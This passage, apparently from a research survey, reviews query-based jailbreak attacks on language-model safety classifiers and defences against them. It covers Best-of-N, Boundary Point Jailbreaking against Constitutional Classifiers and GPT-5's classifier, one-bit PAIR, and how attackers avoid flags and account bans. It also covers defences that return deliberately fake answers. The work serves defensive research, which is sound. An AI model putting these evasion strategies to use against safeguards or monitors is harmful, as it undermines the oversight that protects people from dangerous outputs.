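| Llama 3.1 8B, split questions | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Splitting the questions leaked more in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry was not statistically significant. It also set off the classifier less often. With Mistral on biology, the classifier flagged an average of 0.34 of the roughly six exchanges per attack, compared with 1.15 for PAIR.

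The test favoured splitting because PAIR had to get direct answers to questions the researchers had chosen because the classifier already flagged them. Multiple-choice questions also make the task easier, since the attacker only has to recognise the right option, whereas working instructions would require many correct details in the right order.

Attackers who split questions don't need log-probabilities, explained refusals or reasoning traces, because they learn from the ordinary answers. An operator can limit this leak only by giving fewer or less informative answers. Glukhov and colleagues show that if each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers leak at most k × ε, plus an amount that depends on how the answers are related. ε has to allow for what the attacker already knows. For a guest who has already heard about the garden, the answer about Mondays leaks 2.3 bits instead of 1.2.

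They also describe a defence that meets such a limit by randomly returning empty replies. If an answer could leak up to 2 bits and the limit is 0.5, the service can answer only a quarter of the time. To keep the total to 0.5 bits over ten unrelated answers, it could answer only 2.5% of the time. Honest users who asked the same questions would get equally few answers.

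## Experiments with only a block-or-allow answer

When an operator blocks a prompt, it can withhold scores, explanations, reasoning and partial text, so that the attacker learns only one bit per query, whether the prompt was blocked. Allowed prompts still get an ordinary answer, so this restriction matters most when a safety classifier blocks nearly everything the attacker sends. Researchers attacked image classifiers under the same restriction years earlier, and their results show the effect of hiding scores.

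### Image classifiers that return only a label

An image classifier assigns a picture to a class, such as "dog", and often returns a confidence score. Attackers try to make it choose the wrong class by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees almost no difference. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked one classifier under three levels of feedback. Each attack had to produce a specific wrong class that the researchers had picked at random.

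| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding every score made the attack more than 200 times as expensive, but it still succeeded on 90% of the images. At one commercial service's price at the time, the median attack would have cost about $22 with full scores and about $6,500 without any.

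Most of the increase in the last row comes from estimating the missing scores. To score an image, the attack sent 50 slightly noisy copies and counted how often the classifier still chose the wanted class. An image that keeps its class despite the noise is probably further from the boundary with other classes, so the count works as a rough score. Replacing each of 49,624 queries with 50 gives about 2.5 million queries, close to the measured 2.7 million.

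In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's labels. It starts with an image that the classifier gets wrong and takes small random steps towards the original image, keeping a step only if the classifier still gets the result wrong. It adjusts the step size so that about half of the steps succeed, the rate at which a yes-or-no answer gives the most information.

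The Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million predictions to finish on one standard classifier. A leading attack with full access to the classifier used 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient calculations, and its final changes to the images were no smaller than the Boundary Attack's. The Boundary Attack also worked on two commercial models, one for recognising brands and one for recognising celebrities, using only the name each model returned. Those models were harder to fool, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise.

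*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needs far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack gets little information from a failed step, but HopSkipJump tries a batch of random changes near the boundary and uses both the successes and the failures to estimate the best direction. On a set of small images, about 70% of its results were within a strict limit on visible change after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well.

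When the attacker wanted a particular wrong class, HopSkipJump matched full-access attacks on the small images after 5,000 to 10,000 queries, but on larger photographs it still fell well short after 25,000. *BlackboxBench* (2023), which compared many label-only attacks, found that they generally became more successful and efficient from 2017 to 2022. The best of them also used a surrogate model. An operator who hides scores should therefore expect the extra effort this requires of attackers to shrink over time.

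This kind of search is harder with text than with images, partly because a prompt can only change by whole tokens. A jailbreak search also has no equivalent of the distance to the original picture, which the Boundary Attack tries to reduce. As Davies and colleagues point out, that distance is an easy measure of progress because the attacker can calculate it without querying the classifier.

### Repetition with random changes

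An attacker can also use the block-or-allow answer only to decide when to stop. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each harmful request repeatedly, with random changes to spelling and capitalisation, until a judge found a harmful reply. The changes did not depend on the results of earlier attempts. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded for 89% of 159 requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024. A single unaltered attempt succeeded for only 0.6% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

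Randomly altering a request worked better than repeating it unchanged. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered attempts succeeded on 24% of the requests, 3.5 times the rate for 500 unaltered ones.

The success rate kept rising with the number of attempts, N, but more and more slowly. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Fitting −ln(success rate) = a × attempts^(−b) to these two points gives an a of about 3.2 and a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides −ln(success rate) by about 1.9.

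| Attempts per request | Success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|
| 100 | 41% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 62% (calculated from the formula) |
| 10,000 | 78% (measured) |
| 100,000 | 88% (calculated from the formula) |

The growth is slow because the easiest requests succeed first, leaving ones with smaller and smaller chances of success. If every request had the same 1% chance per attempt, 1,000 attempts would succeed on almost all of them. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes it as well established that averaging over different chances can produce a power law, but argues that the success rate of Best-of-N doesn't follow a clean one.

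The formula is still useful for short-range forecasts. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which attacks eventually reached high success rates, so an operator who relies on them could underestimate the risk. Extrapolating to millions of attempts would be much less reliable.

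Best-of-N finds prompts that work once but often not reliably. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. This may not matter to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, but it makes the prompt a poor basis for a long series of questions.

Even so, Best-of-N can compete with attacks that read the target's replies. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) allowed each attack 100 queries per request on five models and used Llama Guard 4 to judge the replies. On average, Best-of-N succeeded on 81.3% of requests, compared with 70.3% for TAP and 60.8% for PAIR. The table groups the results by type of model. The gpt-oss models are open models from OpenAI.

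| Attack | Llama 3.1 (two sizes) | gpt-oss (two sizes) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 94.5% | 81.5% | 54.5% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 35.8% | 78.5% |
| TAP | 93.0% | 40.3% | 85.0% |

On GPT-4o, both attacks that read the replies did much better than random changes, but on the gpt-oss models they did much worse. He and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo, which also chooses its strategies from the replies, may have done badly on the gpt-oss models because their refusals are very uniform. The same explanation could apply to PAIR and TAP, which would support the case for short, identical refusals. But the gpt-oss models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, and the attacker model, Qwen2.5 7B, was small and may have been poor at learning from any refusal.

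The ranking also depends on how many queries the attacker can send, and feedback helps most when that number is small. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries, but after 100 queries Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Random changes work only if some of them get through, and a strong safety classifier may block every variant of a harmful request. Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford designed Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) for this situation. BPJ compares candidate attacks on test cases that only some of them can get past the classifier, and it makes the cases harder as the candidates improve.

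In November 2025, the team tried BPJ on two of the strongest safeguards then in use: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the classifier that checked prompts to GPT-5. Both tests concerned biological misuse. The only feedback the search received was whether the classifier had flagged each query. The researchers then used a rubric to grade the answers to new questions for specific technical details.

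| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average rubric score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average rubric score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score within 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

Simple follow-up methods, such as asking again, raised the scores against Constitutional Classifiers to 68% on average and 80.4% for the best of 50. The averages leave out empty replies, so they measure how harmful the answers were, not how often the attack got one. The two columns also come from different sets of questions, so the scores don't show which classifier was stronger.

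The attacker has to run the search only once, because an attack that BPJ developed on a single question also worked on unseen questions. If an attacker used the result for 1,000 questions, the 660,000 queries would average 660 per question. PAIR and Best-of-N have to start a new search for each request.

An earlier version of Constitutional Classifiers resisted human attackers well. In a public contest with rewards of up to $15,000, participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on it and found one universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful questions. BPJ used roughly twice as many queries as there were chats, but each cost about a twentieth of a cent, so the price of queries is hardly an obstacle.

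A smaller experiment shows how much the choice of test cases matters. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, to act as a classifier, and compared three attacks that each received one bit per query. BPJ got past the classifier in about 25,000 to 30,000 queries. A version of BPJ that still made the test cases gradually harder, but didn't pick out the most informative ones, took about five times as long on average. Random sampling in the style of Best-of-N never succeeded within the experiment.

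In the same experiment, BPJ needed more than 20 times as many queries against the two commercial classifiers as against GPT-4.1 nano. This suggests that a better classifier can make an attack take more queries even if it reveals no less information.

### What the attack required

The $330 excludes most of the work of breaking Constitutional Classifiers. Davies and colleagues spent months developing BPJ. Because BPJ attacked only the classifier, they also relied on a jailbreak found by people to overcome the main model's refusals. Without such a jailbreak, an attacker's prompt would get past the classifier, but the main model might still refuse it.

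The team withheld the attack prompts and some of the methods that made the search efficient and stable. Experienced research engineers tried to rebuild BPJ from the published paper, and the team found they would need to do substantial further research. Anthropic and OpenAI both replicated the attack with the institute's help and have been working on countermeasures. The results cover only classifiers that give the same prompt the same verdict each time, since the team didn't test highly random ones.

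The most important condition was that the accounts were exempt from bans. The search triggered a very large number of flags, and the researchers think OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary account. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but would have to obtain those accounts and replace any that OpenAI closed.

In earlier work on image classifiers, *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that the total number of queries is a misleading measure of how practical an attack is, because a flagged query can get an account throttled or suspended and an allowed one usually doesn't. They redesigned label-only attacks to set off between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flags. Some of the new attacks needed only moderately more queries in total, but others needed far more.

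According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), classifiers flag about half of the queries in existing label-only attacks, while attacks designed to avoid flags can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. An attacker who triggers fewer blocks generally learns less from each query. If the target blocks only 1% of the prompts, each reply carries at most 0.08 bits on average, so collecting the same information takes at least 12 times as many queries as at a 50% block rate. The most informative queries therefore also leave the most evidence, which helps a defence that looks at queries together.

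### PAIR with one-bit feedback

BPJ starts with random text, but an attacker can also have a language model write the candidates. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, adapted PAIR so that its attacker model received only "block" or "allow" after each attempt. As a baseline for their study of stateful defences, they ran this version against a classifier that judged each query alone. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model they had instructed to give one-word verdicts.

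The experiments used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They also included BPJ and a version of PAIR that only sampled first attempts, without using the verdicts to improve them.

| Attack | Query budget per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts only, no learning | 4,800 | 60% |
| PAIR with one-bit feedback | 9,600 | 80% |
| BPJ | 250,000 | 77% |

The attacker model accounts for much of PAIR's success. Its first attempts, written without feedback, succeeded on 60% of the requests. Learning from the verdicts can explain at most the other 20 percentage points, and some of those must come from the doubled budget. If the success rate grew with the number of attempts as it did for Best-of-N on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling the budget alone would have raised it from 60% to about 66%. Feedback would then account for roughly 14 points, or about five of the 35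 requests.

PAIR succeeded on only one more request than BPJ, and the researchers had chosen 30 of the 35 requests because BPJ struggled with them on another classifier. On ten easier requests, BPJ succeeded every time within about 12,000 queries. PAIR still looks much more efficient against this classifier, but a classifier built by instructing a general model is probably weaker than Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trained for the task. An attacker model's first guesses might almost never get past the stronger system, which would leave PAIR little to learn from.

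PAIR needs far fewer queries when it can read the target's replies. In He and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 79.5% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 78.5% on GPT-4o, nearly the same as its 80% with one-bit feedback. It used an average of 28.5 and 29.2 queries, even with every failed search counted as 100. He and colleagues allowed 100 queries per request, while Sabolić and colleagues allowed 9,600 in their one-bit tests, about 100 times as many.

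That ratio is only a rough guide to the value of the text, because some differences between the two experiments raise it and others lower it. The one-bit task was harder partly because Sabolić and colleagues chose difficult requests and their attack had to include each request word for word, while ordinary PAIR can rephrase it. The 9,600 queries are also a maximum, and successful searches could stop much earlier.

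However, the one-bit experiment had a lower standard for success. An attack succeeded if the classifier allowed the prompt, and the researchers didn't check whether a model would answer it. In He and colleagues' tests, the model had to give a reply that the judge rated harmful. Requiring a harmful answer in both experiments would probably have made the one-bit attack more expensive and widened the gap.

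Ilyas and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they used the same image classifier and task throughout. Their factor of more than 200 is of the same order, but it compares labels with full numerical scores rather than with text, and later label-only attacks are much more efficient.

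## Experiments on defences that hide, blur or falsify the signal

Boundary Point Jailbreaking relied only on whether each prompt was blocked or allowed to guide its search. An operator who has already reduced replies to that single bit can still make it harder to use by hiding which safeguard blocked a prompt, adding randomness to scores and verdicts, or deliberately returning false information.

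Falsifying the signal reduced attack success the most, in one test from 58.3% to 8.6%. But many of the attacks tested stop as soon as their own judge reports success, and an attacker who knows about the deception can keep going. None of the three approaches does much against prompts that an attacker has prepared on a surrogate model.

### Hiding which safeguard blocked a prompt

A service with several safeguards can refuse at different stages. An input classifier may block the prompt, the model itself may refuse, or an output classifier may block the answer. If attackers can tell these cases apart, they can learn from each refusal how far the prompt got.

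A combination lock with three wheels of ten digits has 1,000 combinations. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can solve the wheels one at a time in at most 30 tries. Feedback from each safeguard similarly helps an attacker get past them one at a time, although a change that gets past one safeguard can make the attack fail against another.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on a system with this structure. The system protected Qwen3 14B, an open model, with an input classifier and an output classifier, both made by prompting a smaller general model with instructions and examples. The requests came from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful questions about weapons. An attack that only rephrased the requests persuasively never succeeded. The researchers then tried two stronger attacks.

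| | Blocking component visible | Prepared on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 71% | 33% |
| Computing time | 507 GPU-hours | 15 GPU-hours |
| Approximate cost | $1,000 | $30 |
| Feedback during the search | Target's block-or-allow verdicts | Surrogate's numerical scores |

The gap of 38 percentage points does not measure the value of hiding the component, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. The first used 34 times as much computing time and chose its final version from more candidates. The second had more precise feedback because the attacker could read the surrogate's scores.

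The researchers also saved time by checking the surrogate attack's candidates against the target's individual classifiers, which an attacker without access to those classifiers could not do. The 33% may therefore be too high for an attacker who can't see the components, or too low for one with a larger budget. A clean test would run the first attack twice on the same system, once with the blocking component visible and once with identical refusals.

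Both attacks also faced a stricter system than most companies could offer. McKenzie and colleagues set the classifiers to refuse 15% of a set of harmless prompts, a rate they call impractically high. Some of those prompts came from a collection of questions that models often refuse by mistake, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

### Making refusals look alike

McKenzie and colleagues advise operators to make refusals look similar whether they come from a classifier or from the model. An operator could have the model write a refusal whenever a classifier blocks a prompt. Alternatively, the operator could replace every refusal with the same fixed sentence, which would also give an attacker model less information, but this requires a reliable way to recognise the model's own refusals.

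Even when refusals are worded identically, their timing can reveal which classifier blocked the prompt. A refusal arrives sooner when the input classifier blocks the prompt than when the model answers and the output classifier blocks the answer. The researchers suggest running each query through every stage, even after an early stage has flagged it. A blocked prompt then uses as much computing as an answered one, and honest users wait longer to learn that a classifier has blocked them by mistake.

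Their remaining advice is about access to the classifiers themselves. If a company releases the weights of a classifier or a closely related model, or offers either one as a separate moderation service, attackers can practise on it without going through the rest of the system.

### Adding noise to a score

An operator who wants to keep returning a score can make it less precise. Suppose a classifier's confidence scores for two prompts differ by 0.01. Without noise, the attacker can tell which prompt is better by reading each score once. If the operator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, one reading of each is almost useless for comparing them.

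The attacker can, however, send both prompts repeatedly and average the scores. If each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of

σ / √n

so 100 readings reduce the noise from 0.1 to 0.01, and 10,000 reduce it to 0.001. By the formula used earlier to compare two prompts, the attacker needs about 770 readings of each prompt to detect the difference of 0.01. Doubling the noise quadruples this to about 3,070.

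Noise therefore delays an attacker by an amount that an operator can calculate. Boundary Point Jailbreaking cost roughly a twentieth of a cent per query. At that price, comparing two prompts with 770 readings of each costs about 77 cents. A search with 1,000 such comparisons needs about 1.5 million queries, which would cost about $770 and take five months at 10,000 queries a day. The real delay would probably be shorter, because a search can tolerate some wrong comparisons and an attacker can use several accounts.

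Averaging repeated readings cancels the noise only if the noise is new each time. A service could calculate the noise from the prompt, so that the same prompt always receives the same score. The attacker would then have to average over slightly different versions of the prompt, much as Ilyas and colleagues used noisy copies of an image.

Noise in the score can hurt honest customers more than attackers. A customer who uses the score to sort messages normally reads it once per message and gets the full error, while an attacker can take hundreds of readings to reduce the error.

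Rounding also hides small improvements. If a service rounds to one decimal place, scores of 0.32 and 0.34 both appear as 0.3, however often the attacker repeats the query. An operator who also adds noise has to add it after rounding to keep the difference hidden. If the service adds noise of 0.1 before rounding, the reported scores vary between values such as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and their averages settle near 0.32 and 0.34, so an attacker can tell the two apart by averaging. If the service rounds first, both averages settle at 0.3.

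Adding noise to a score is different from making the model's wording more random. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment, attacks needed fewer queries when the model's output was more random.

### Choosing between classifiers at random

An operator can also blur a block-or-allow verdict, for example by choosing at random between two classifiers for each query. Davies and colleagues did not test Boundary Point Jailbreaking against highly random classifiers.

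The direct effect on a search is modest. A prompt that gets past only one of the two classifiers is now allowed half of the time. If the attacker sends it ten times, the chance that the service blocks it every time is about one in a thousand. Ten repetitions are therefore enough to recognise such a prompt reliably, and each test needs at most about ten times as many queries.

Choosing between two classifiers at random can even give the attacker information that a fixed rule would hide. Each prompt passes 0%, 50% or 100% of the time, and from a 50% rate the attacker can infer that the prompt beats one classifier and then concentrate on the other. If the service ran both classifiers and blocked any prompt that either flagged, the attacker couldn't distinguish a prompt that beat one from a prompt that beat neither.

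Running both classifiers also stops more attacks than choosing one at random. Suppose each classifier misses 1% of an attacker's prompts, and their mistakes are independent. A random choice lets through 1% of the prompts, the same as a single classifier, while running both lets through only 0.01%. Real classifiers share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Running both takes twice as much computing and causes more false alarms. If each classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts, the pair could block up to 2%.

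*D-Judge* tested a related defence, SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the results. SmoothLLM reduced the average success rate of five conversational attacks on GPT-4o only from 58.3% to 55.2%. These attacks rely on the meaning of a conversation, which usually stays the same when a few characters change.

### Returning fake answers

A service can also try to make the attacker's judge count a failed attack as a success. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called ProAct that does this whenever the model refuses. One model detects the refusal and summarises the topic, and a second writes a harmless text that looks like a harmful answer. A third stands in for the attacker's judge and sends the text back for revision until it looks convincing. The result might be a meaningless string of emoji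 with a note calling it encoded instructions.

The table shows success rates on 100 requests from HarmBench. DAGR is a newer attack that uses single prompts, and X-Teaming spreads an attack over a conversation.

| Attack | Qwen2.5 32B, no defence | Qwen2.5 32B, ProAct | GPT-5 mini, no defence | GPT-5 mini, ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 46% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| TAP | 67% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| DAGR | 85% | 38% | 32% | 3% |
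| X-Teaming | 99% | 64% | 54% | 29% |

ProAct worked best against PAIR and TAP, which stop at the first reply that their judge accepts. On another set of requests, the researchers traced an average of 69% of the successful defences to the attacker's judge accepting a fake answer and ending the search. Better judges did not reliably catch the fakes. GPT-5 gave 100 of them an average score of 4.52 out of 5 for compliance, compared with 4.80 from GPT-4.1 mini.

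Zhao and colleagues also argue that ordinary refusals help attackers, but their evidence is weak. They found that 12% of PAIR attacks on an input filter had succeeded after the first step, 36% after the third and 100% after the fifth. They included only attacks that eventually succeeded, so the figure had to reach 100%.

ProAct had no effect on scores on IFEval, a test of how well models follow ordinary instructions. This is unsurprising because ProAct acts only after a refusal, and models rarely refuse such instructions. The test does not measure how ProAct affects honest users whose requests the model wrongly refuses.

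For harmless requests, the defence added an average of 374 input tokens and 3.4 output tokens, mostly to check for a refusal. An operator could use the same check to replace refusals with a fixed sentence, without deception.

### Keeping attackers busy

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence designed to waste an attacker's time rather than end the search early. It uses four AI agents. One delays and gives vague replies, another writes long, technical-sounding answers that contain nothing useful, a third records the attacker's behaviour, and the fourth coordinates the others.

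The researchers tested HoneyTrap on 100 harmful conversations of 3 to 10 turns, using models from 2023 and 2024. With HoneyTrap, average attack success rates ranged from 5.7% on GPT-4 to 14.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. The best competing defence for each model averaged 11.8% on GPT-4 and 22.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. The main comparison doesn't include undefended models, so it doesn't show how much HoneyTrap reduced attack success in total.

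HoneyTrap's "mislead success rate" of 53% to 67% is also less informative than its name suggests, because it describes the replies and does not show that an attacker acted on them. Li and colleagues counted a conversation as misleading if a judge scored at least one reply 2 out of 5, meaning plausible but useless.

The delay is a minor obstacle for an automated search. HoneyTrap takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per exchange. At 1.5 seconds, a PAIR search of 90 queries sent one after another would take just over two minutes. A search of 660,000 queries would take more than 11 days, but an attacker who sent 100 queries at a time would need less than three hours. The operator also pays for the extra agents, and the researchers measured a throughput drop of about 20%.

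On 100 harmless conversations, models with HoneyTrap received average helpfulness scores between 7.06 and 8.39. Li and colleagues conclude that the defence does not harm normal use, but they give no scores for the same models without it.

### When the detector is wrong

Deception is most harmful when a service mistakes an honest user for an attacker. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless queries. Out of 100,000 queries, it flags 90 from attackers and 999 from honest users. If the service gives a fake answer to every flagged query, more than nine in ten fake answers go to honest users.

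These people can at least tell from a plain refusal that they need to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A nurse who asks about the symptoms of an overdose will probably realise that something is wrong if the reply is a string of emoji, but might act on a vague, professional-sounding answer from a system like HoneyTrap. Customers who know that a service sometimes gives false answers on purpose also have less reason to trust its correct ones.

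The operator could send fake answers only to accounts that show strong evidence of an attack. Fewer honest users would receive them, but attackers would get ordinary refusals until enough evidence had built up, and those refusals can already guide a search.

### Rewriting every reply

D-Judge rewrites every reply, so it doesn't need a detector. A small model changes the wording, usually to make the reply look more harmful, and another model checks that the meaning has stayed the same. If the check fails, the system tries again, up to five times. The attacker's judge then gives high scores to harmless replies, so the search either stops too early or builds on the wrong prompts.

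D-Judge reduced the average success rate of five conversational attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%. ProAct reduced it only to 42.4%, perhaps because these attacks begin with innocent questions that the model doesn't refuse. D-Judge also worked against attacks that search for a single prompt, cutting PAIR's success rate from 64.0% to 30.0% and TAP's from 80.2% to 36.0%. The researchers judged success by the model's original reply when the attack ended, so the rewriting could not distort the result.

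The next table shows how the attacker's choices affected the defence against X-Teaming, the most successful of the five attacks against D-Judge.

| Attacker's judge and stopping rule | No defence | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 5-point scale, stop at top score | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5-point scale, continue after top score | 73.0% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o, 4-point scale | 51.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 4-point scale | 59.8% | 25.3% |
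| GPT-5.4, 4-point scale | 65.2% | 34.8% |

Attacks on D-Judge succeeded nearly twice as often when the attacker continued after a top score, and more than five times as often when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o as the judge. An attacker could make both changes at once. The second result is worrying for operators because attackers can switch to better judges as soon as such judges become available.

The researchers also trained a version of D-Judge that makes replies look less harmful. X-Teaming succeeded on 34.8% of requests against this version and needed more attempts. This version can't make attackers stop early at a false success, so the result is good evidence that misleading scores can also slow a search directly.

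D-Judge affects every reply, including those to honest users. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, GPT-4's average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34, with the largest fall in writing, from 9.65 to 8.25. MT-Bench uses a model as its judge, and the rewriting may have distorted that judge's scores too. Scores hardly changed on IFEval, which doesn't rely on a judge's opinion. Rewriting would also add about four seconds to a 500-token answer, at the reported speed and an average of 1.5 rewrites.

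The larger concern is that rewriting can change the meaning of answers on sensitive subjects. In one example, the original reply described how some people illegally download copyrighted material and warned of fines and prison. The rewritten version told the user to do it and accept the penalties, but the automatic check approved it as having the same meaning. Human reviewers examined a sample of rewrites and found that about one in ten of those approved by the check did not provide the same amount of usable information as the original.

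### Changing the defence during the attack

Attackers also depend on the target staying the same, because a reply is a poor guide to the next attempt if the defence has since changed. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that changes as prompts arrive. A small model rewrites every prompt before it reaches the target, to make harmful requests more obvious and harmless ones clearer. If the target refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the small model so that the target is more likely to refuse similar prompts. It updates the small model after every five inputs.

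An attacker who keeps sending variants of one request could push this training too far in one direction. The researchers therefore weaken any part of an update that points the same way as recent updates and mix in old examples of harmful and harmless prompts.

AutoDAN, an attack method that evolves prompts by combining and mutating them, drew harmful replies from GPT-4o mini at a rate of 67% without a defence and 56% with SmoothLLM, as judged by Llama Guard. Rewriting alone reduced the rate to 40%. Adding learning during the attack reduced it to 23%, so learning accounted for 17 points of the 44-point drop.

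Kaneko and colleagues also report better answers to harmless questions, which would make this one of the few defences that help honest users. But if the target wrongly refuses a harmless question, the update rule treats the question as harmful and makes similar refusals more likely. The old harmless examples should limit this, but they may not cover the subject of the mistaken refusal. An attacker might also trigger refusals on purpose to make the service less useful to others.

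### Attackers who know about the defence

Defences often look strong until someone designs an attack for them. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which came from papers that reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, against two defences that add or repeat instructions, the attack success rate was as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks and above 95% with an adapted search.

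None of the 12 defences is covered in this section, but one, MELON, resembles some that are. It defends against prompt injection by running the AI agent a second time with a hidden instruction and comparing the two runs, so it relies on a secret. A search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the method. ProAct, HoneyTrap and D-Judge rely on a similar secret, since they work best when the attacker does not suspect that replies may be false.

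D-Judge has had the most relevant testing of the three. Warning the judge about rewriting made no difference, but removing the rule that ended the search at a top score did. The experiments did not include an attacker who trains a new judge on rewritten replies, which would be a harder test.

Zhao and colleagues used existing attacks without adapting them to ProAct. Li and colleagues describe one of their tests of HoneyTrap as adaptive, but the test used single prompts prepared in advance, not an attacker who learned from the defence. Kaneko and colleagues tested their system on attack methods left out of its initial training. This is a useful check, but those attacks were not designed against the system. McKenzie and colleagues recommend uniform refusals and timing but do not test how well these work.

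Human attackers are another gap in this evidence. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset. A person can read the replies and check whether a supposed success contains anything useful, without depending on an automated judge.

Nasr and colleagues asked whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could break a defence at all, so a defence that only slows the attacker's search would fail this test. Noise and uniform refusals can still be worthwhile if the extra queries they force on the attacker give the operator time to notice the attack and close the account.

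### Surrogates

Attackers can run the search on a surrogate model and send only the finished prompts to the target, however little the target reveals. The prompts work if the two systems make similar mistakes. No API setting can prevent this, because most of the search happens on the surrogate.

In McKenzie and colleagues' test, the surrogate attack sent the target only 40 queries per request and had a 33% success rate. An attacker would achieve the same rate if each query independently had about a 1% chance of working.

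The counting argument from the theory section shows why this weakens every defence that withholds signals. When each prompt has at most a one-in-a-million chance of working, one-bit feedback lowers the minimum number of queries for an even chance of success from 500,000 to 19. If preparation on a surrogate raises each prompt's chance to 1%, the minimum is 50 queries without the feedback and 6 with it. Hiding the last bit then adds as few as 44 queries to the attack, compared with almost half a million without the preparation.

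False feedback has the same weakness. D-Judge's developers acknowledge that it is unlikely to work against prompts an attacker has already perfected on other models, because the attacker no longer needs feedback to improve them.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that operators train classifiers on private data or build them from a non-public model, which can make surrogates less accurate. Their own target was an easier case because its classifiers and the surrogate's were both general open models prompted for the task. They also expect their surrogate attack to fail against an output classifier that checks an answer while the model is still writing it.

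Many smaller companies protect their own products with open safety classifiers or a large company's moderation service, and they would lose that protection if every provider kept these tools private.

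## Experiments on defences that link queries together

An operator can also leave the replies unchanged and try to detect an attacker's iterative search. Such an attacker sends many similar prompts, and the target usually blocks a large share of them. A stateless defence cannot detect this pattern because it judges each prompt alone, whereas a stateful defence records earlier queries and judges each new one together with them.

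In experiments, stateful defences stopped ordinary searches almost completely, but attacks designed for these defences got past them. The defences also blocked many more harmless queries.

### Image classifiers

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed one of the first stateful defences. The system stores each account's recent images and measures how far every new image is from the 50 most similar ones. It uses a neural network to compare them, so that rotating or brightening an image doesn't make it look new. If the average distance is too small, the service closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it.

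Existing attacks still succeeded, but they used up many accounts. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and 288 accounts to alter one image, and the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts. Each account lasted about 51 queries, which is close to the minimum because the detector needs 50 stored images for its comparison. The best attack that Chen and colleagues adapted to the defence needed only 97 accounts, but it succeeded 76% of the time rather than every time.

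Closing an account also reveals to the attacker that the last image was too similar to earlier ones. The researchers estimate that a careful attacker could learn about 5.6 bits about the detector from each closure. If the service waits to close the account until the number of queries reaches a power of two, each closure reveals at most 4.4 bits, but an attack might then need only half as many accounts, which is a large drawback for such a small reduction.

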